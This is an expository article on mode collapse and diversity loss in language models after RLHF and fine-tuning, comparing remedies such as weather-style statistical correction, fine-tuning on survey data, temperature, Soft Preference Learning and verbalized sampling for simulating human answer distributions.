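The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread largely through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In November 2022, a user called janus described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that the base model answered in many ways. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 strongly favored a few numbers. The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

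It then turned out that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored highest. Janus corrected the post and removed RLHF from the title. In a 2023 follow-up on the same forum, "RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse", Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge did not find the effect in an RLHF model.

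The observations were sound, but the explanation was wrong, or at least too specific. Keeping only the outputs that raters score highest also moves a model toward preferred responses, without a reward model or KL penalty. This correction fits the Olmo results, which also show a large loss of diversity from supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's output can be too diverse or too uniform compared with the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning on the target data can bring the diversity closer to the target in both cases. The digital twins of German survey participants also came from post-trained models, and their answers had nearly the same spread as people's on average. Measuring a model's spread on a particular task is therefore safer than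 inferring it from how the model was trained.

### Questions with a right answer

Defenders of preference tuning can reply that much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a question has one correct answer, a model that spreads its probability over several answers is less accurate. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for preference matching only where the response depends on opinions or preferences. Slocum and colleagues add that disagreement between raters can be noise. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random error. Overweighting the majority then cancels out individual errors, as a vote would.

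Karouzos and colleagues tested the reply by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct outputs should have stayed as varied as before. The result depended on the task. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity also appeared among correct outputs, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. The figure was 38% on a second set and 57–64% on mathematics problems. It reached 83% on prompts with formatting rules, such as a required length, which leave a model free to write many different texts.

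Variety can be valuable even when only one final answer is right, because there may be several ways to reach it. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another. A model tuned on these preferences at $\beta = 0.1$ uses the more popular method 98% of the time. If a problem can only be solved by the other method, the model has a 16% chance of trying it in ten attempts, compared with 99% for a model that kept the 60–40 split. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable answers often has this effect, making a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

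On GSM8K, though, narrowing the distribution was clearly worthwhile. Voting, or taking the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers to each question were nearly all the same. Yet the Think model was right 93% of the time on its first attempt, more often than the base model was even with voting. A narrow distribution helps only when it settles on the right answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

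A model that simulates people should reproduce the spread of their answers even when a question has a right answer. SimBench includes factual quizzes, and the human distributions for these include the participants' errors. A model that always chooses the correct option misrepresents these participants, just as a model that always gives the same opinion misrepresents a divided public. A company testing whether customers will understand a set of instructions needs simulated customers who misunderstand them as often as real ones do.

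## Restoring the distribution by retraining, correction and prompting

Forecasters routinely correct ensembles without changing the weather model. They compare past forecasts with the weather that followed, fit a simple formula to the differences, and apply it to new forecasts. A developer who has some human answers can correct a language model's output in the same way, or can instead train the model further or prompt it differently.

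### A shift and a change of spread

The standard weather correction is nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, also known as ensemble model output statistics. It replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ depend on the members:

$$\mu = a + b\,\bar x, \qquad \sigma^2 = c + d\,s^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ remove bias, and $c$ and $d$ correct the spread. If the ensemble's spread says nothing about how large the error will be, $d$ comes out near zero and every forecast gets the same variance. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) uses this form with $c^2$ and $d^2$ as coefficients, so that the variance can't become negative.

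In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) tested the method on the University of Washington's under-dispersed ensemble. Its five members started from different analyses of the current weather, so the researchers gave each its own weight in the mean. For each new forecast, they chose the coefficients that gave the lowest CRPS over a sliding window of 40 earlier days. Intervals that should have contained two thirds of the observations contained 65.9% for air pressure and 68.6% for temperature. When they fitted the coefficients with the log score instead, the temperature intervals were wider and contained 72.7%.

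In about 28% of the pressure forecasts, the corrected interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble.

In the giving example, stretching the narrow model's answers to twice their distance from 0.5 corrects the model completely. Stretching doesn't help the constant model, because its members don't differ. Only $c$ can give that model any spread, and it adds the same spread in every situation. Stretching also can't correct an error of shape, as in the model that gives only 0.21 or 0.79.

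Correcting one variable at a time also doesn't capture the dependence between variables or places. *COBASE* (2025) notes this limit in the same regression, which it fits to the previous 30 days. Similarly, a survey simulation corrected question by question can still have the wrong correlations between answers.

### Correcting survey answers with a few known ones

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a comparable correction to survey distributions. If a model gives four answer options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while people give them 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, each option becomes a training example with the model's share as the input and the human share as the target. A regression fitted to these examples predicts human shares from the model's shares, and the predictions are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

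The study used 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. It fitted the regressions on 80% of the questions and tested them on questions not used for fitting. The score is 100 minus the Wasserstein distance, with the distance expressed as a percentage of the scale's width. The table shows averages over the five main models when the prompt didn't describe a group.

| Elicitation | Before correction | After correction |
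|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Five sampled answers | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| One answer to each of five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 |

Correction improved 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and elicitation method, and the average gain was 16.3%. One to ten questions with known human distributions were usually enough.

The small amount of data needed may be a warning sign. The regression uses only the size of a share, so it has to treat the two options at 20% alike, although people chose one of them five times as often as the other. Such a formula can reduce its error most easily by pulling all shares toward equality. After correction, nine of the 15 combinations of model and elicitation method had exactly the same score on the World Values Survey, 80.3, and Claude, Llama and Mistral had identical scores within each income group. This would happen if the regression gave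 every option the same share, whatever the model's output. The main results don't include the score for a guess of equal shares, which would have shown whether it did.

The correction also made the models match some groups less well. On questions about science and health, the average score for stated percentages rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. Kambhatla and colleagues used one regression for all groups, so groups that the models already matched well got the same adjustment as those they matched badly. Each group had only four to six test examples, and few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Kambhatla and colleagues expect a separate correction for each group to work better, but this would require human answers from every group.

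### The collision ratio

Fine-tuning on human answers changes the model itself, so it can also change which answer is most probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures whether this brings a model's diversity to the human level. The measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)},$$

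where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. The collision ratio $R$ is above 1 if the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and below 1 if it does so less. When 70% of people answer yes, two of them agree with probability 0.58. The majority model always agrees with itself, so its ratio is 1/0.58, or 1.72. A fifty-fifty model has a ratio of 0.86.

Training on a different sample of human answers would produce a slightly different model. Let $b(y)$ be the difference between the average trained model's probability of $y$ and the true one. Then the expected ratio is

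$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_y \operatorname{Var}\big(q(y)\big)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

Because of the variance term, small training sets tend to narrow a model's distribution of answers. Suppose training makes the model copy the shares in a sample of $n$ yes-or-no answers. Those shares are right on average, so $b$ is zero, but the variance term is $0.42/n$. With one answer, the model becomes certain of it and $R$ is 1.72. With ten answers, the expected ratio is 1.07.

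Squared bias also raises the ratio, but alignment can lower it. Alignment is positive if the model gives too much probability to popular answers, and negative if it gives them too little. For the fifty-fifty model, squared bias is 0.08 and alignment is −0.16, which together produce the ratio of 0.86. So fine-tuning on limited data does not inherently push the ratio up or down. The researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, and the errors went in both directions.

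With enough data, the error has to shrink. The study proves that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The collision probability is the probability that two independent draws match. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, so the human and model collision probabilities differ by at most the distance between the distributions of human answer pairs and model answer pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Because the answers in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice that of a single answer. The collision probabilities therefore differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

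Fine-tuning minimizes the log score and with it this divergence, so a model with a nearly perfect log score can't have badly wrong diversity. But the bound is loose: for the fifty-fifty model, it allows a gap of 0.29, while the actual gap is 0.08. It also gives no useful guarantee for long texts, because the divergences add up across tokens and the bound exceeds 1 once their sum does.

### Surveys and programs after fine-tuning

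The researchers then fine-tuned four small models, with two to four billion parameters, on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer letter, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

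Very small training sets made Qwen3.5-2B worse. On the General Social Survey, its ratio rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before recovering. With more than about 3,000 human answers, the median ratios of all four models stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as diverse as people's, but the two distributions can still differ. If 70% of people answer yes and a model does so 30% of the time, the ratio is 1 even though the model gets the majority answer wrong. Before training, the median total variation distance between model and human answers was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey. About a third or more of Qwen3.5-2B's answers would therefore have had to change to match people's, even though their diversity was nearly right.

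The distance fell with training, to between 0.057 and 0.109 with all the data, and it kept falling long after the ratios had settled. Measured against respondents whose answers were not used in training or validation, it fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Part of the remaining distance is sampling noise, because some of these comparisons used only five human answers.

All of these tests used questions from the training set, and at most the respondents were new. The full General Social Survey training set contained about 12,500 answers per question. A researcher with that much data could often read the distribution directly from it, so the result mainly shows that models can learn human diversity, not that they can supply missing data.

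The researchers compared 32 programs from each model per programming problem with accepted human solutions. Identical programs are rare, so they replaced exact matches with a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how many edits it takes to turn one program's structure into the other's. On this measure, some models started above the human level and others below it.

| Model | Ratio before training | Ratio after training | Valid programs before | Valid programs after |
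|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |

Only programs that Python could parse counted toward the ratio, so the starting value for Qwen3.5-4B is based on a small and possibly unusual part of its output.

### Spread from a higher temperature

A developer can also move the collision ratio to 1 without training, by raising the temperature. Suppose 70% of people answer yes but a model does so only 5% of the time. At a temperature of about 3.5, the model answers yes 30% of the time and $R$ is 1. That is closer to the human rate but still 40 percentage points too low, and the model still answers no more often than yes. The added randomness also makes a simulated person contradict earlier answers more often than real people do.

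*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* compares adjusting the temperature with fine-tuning on American opinion polls, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately reduced it to 0.11, but this requires already knowing the human answers. The fine-tuned model reached 0.13 on questions it had not been trained on.

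### Learning the differences between groups

Fine-tuning a model to reproduce the share of respondents giving each answer in a small survey also reproduces that survey's sampling errors. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) therefore ask, in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, whether a trained model can match the full population's answers more closely than its training data does.

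Their method has two stages. The first fits the model's token probabilities to the shares observed in each group. The second uses pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban residents who are otherwise alike. It estimates the average shift in answers across many such pairs, applies that shift to the larger group's distribution, and trains only the model's prediction for the smaller group toward the result. A group of ten people gives a very noisy estimate of its opinions, but the typical difference between rural and urban people is estimated from far more data.

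They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people from five large surveys and took the full surveys as the truth. With Qwen3-4B, the average Wasserstein distances were:

| Source of the distribution | Distance from the full survey |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.808 |
| Shares in the training sample | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 |

The untrained model was about six times as far from the truth as the sample a researcher would already have. Distribution Shift Alignment was closer to the truth than the sample in 94–99% of groups, and ordinary fine-tuning was closer in 48–63%. Huang and colleagues calculate that Distribution Shift Alignment reduces the number of real respondents needed for a given accuracy by 53–69%. The advantage is marginal when the sample is large.

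The second stage assumes that an attribute has the same effect whatever the person's other attributes are. Place of residence may matter more for older people than for younger ones, and the averaging would hide this difference. Statisticians already use multilevel regression to borrow information from similar groups. The comparison includes no such model, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on using a language model.

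### Training a model to sample at random

Some models can describe a distribution but can't draw from it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to draw from distributions in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They prompted the models for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, so the correct probability of every output is known.

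One version trains the model on numbers drawn from the distribution, and the other trains it on the correct probabilities for each next token. If 30% of the draws should begin with the digit 4, for example, the target for that first token is 0.3, and the target for the second token depends on the first. The second version needed about a tenth as many training steps as the first.

They trained twelve models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on twelve others. The Wasserstein distance typically fell by a factor of two to four, and the two versions did about equally well. Some of the new distributions had several separate peaks, which none of the training distributions had within their range, so the models had not just memorized the examples.

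The training also changed how models answered requests in plain language. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Chandar Research Lab reports that before training, Qwen3-14B put 80% of its probability on Wednesday when asked for a random weekday. After training, its top answer had about 40%. When a Gemma model was asked for random cities, its four most common answers fell from 74% of its samples to 15% or 24%, depending on the version. Many of the models got worse at arithmetic, as measured on GSM8K.

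None of these tests compared the outputs with human answers. The training may help a model reproduce a distribution it has already learned, but it doesn't provide the distribution of human answers. Even for weekdays, an equal spread may not match human answers, since people asked to name a "random" day may also favor some days.

### A separate control for diversity

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, the bonus for spread and the pull toward the starting policy, separate coefficients in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

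$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_0(y).$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the usual objective. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the optimal odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With even starting odds, raising $\alpha$ to 1 brings A's share back to 70% whatever $\beta$ is. A small $\beta$ also makes the starting policy matter less. If that policy chooses A 10% of the time, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give it a share of 65%, compared with 21% when both coefficients are 1.

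Raising $\alpha$ is like applying a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ to whole responses. The ordinary temperature applies to each token separately, so the risk of nonsense grows with the length of the text. If it raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 100-token text contains none falls from 90% to 37%. In one example, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor normally and then drifted into fragments of computer code.

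Slocum and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and compared them on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairings. On six of them, it also beat every sampling method they tried. When models had 128 attempts at each hard school mathematics problem, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more problems than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems.

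The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between the usual setting and 1, so matching the raters' shares exactly reduced quality somewhat. The method is also designed to match raters' preferences rather than people's own answers.

### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. The program then draws one according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This extends the method of stated percentages to questions without fixed options. The reasoning is that asking for a distribution keeps the model from defaulting to the most typical joke, as it would if asked for only one.

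In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and the gain was larger for more capable models. But much of the gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers and finds that verbalized sampling does about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, coverage was 68.6% with the original verbalized prompt and 68.1% with the plain request. With the instructions in a different part of the prompt, coverage was 84.3% with verbalized sampling and 89.8% with the plain request.

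A method that produces more diverse outputs than direct prompting doesn't necessarily reproduce the human distribution. Simulated customer complaints, for example, may become more varied because the model now includes complaints that no customer would make. Comparing them with real complaints using a kernel score can reveal this.

### Transfer and lost abilities

Remedies that learn from human data work best on questions and populations similar to those in the data. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on data from 46 countries and tested it without further adaptation. On new questions, Distribution Shift Alignment brought the model's answers closer to the human distribution, with a distance 21% smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. The reduction was 12% for eight African countries outside the training set, and 8% when both the questions and the countries were new. Huang and colleagues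 suggest that the group differences a model learns from one population may not hold in another.

Gains from training also transfer unevenly between topics. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trained the small Llama model on one of eight poll topics at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every pairing of training and test topics showed improvement, but the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID to trust in institutions. Some of the general improvement may come from the model learning to spread probability over answer letters, which would help on any poll.

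Open-ended answers were harder, and training on Family Feud questions reduced the total variation distance on new questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of the new questions, the trained model still gave no answer that matched a recorded human answer.

That model also got worse at tasks with no obvious connection to Family Feud. When asked for a short story, it broke off early about one time in three, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model had probably learned to stop early. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went up. The model trained on opinion polls wrote free text much as before, but its MMLU accuracy fell. These results come from one very small model, and the losses may be smaller in larger ones. A developer can avoid the problem by using the retrained model only for simulation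 and keeping the original for everything else.

### Fitting and testing on the same score

A score measured on the data used for fitting is too favorable. Suppose a researcher takes the shares given by eight players and uses them as the forecast for those same eight players. In the giving example, the expected CRPS is

$$0.167\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = 0.146,$$

which is better than the 0.167 of a model that matches the population perfectly. On new players, the same forecast only ties with the narrow model. New data reveal the difference, provided they are new in the way that matters. If the simulation will answer new questions, testing it with new respondents to the old questions isn't enough.

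New data only partly solve the problem, because a score can miss a fault. For example, a temperature chosen to bring the collision ratio to 1 will often do so on new respondents too, even if the model favors the wrong answer.

Gneiting and colleagues used a better procedure in the weather study. They fitted the coefficients with the CRPS, then checked the forecasts for later days with PIT histograms, the coverage of prediction intervals and the log score. A developer who fits a survey simulation with the log score could similarly hold back some questions and respondents, then check rank histograms for each group, correlations between questions, and how consistently each persona answers when asked again. If the developer uses the results to adjust the model, the next test needs fresh data, because the held-back data have become part of the fitting.
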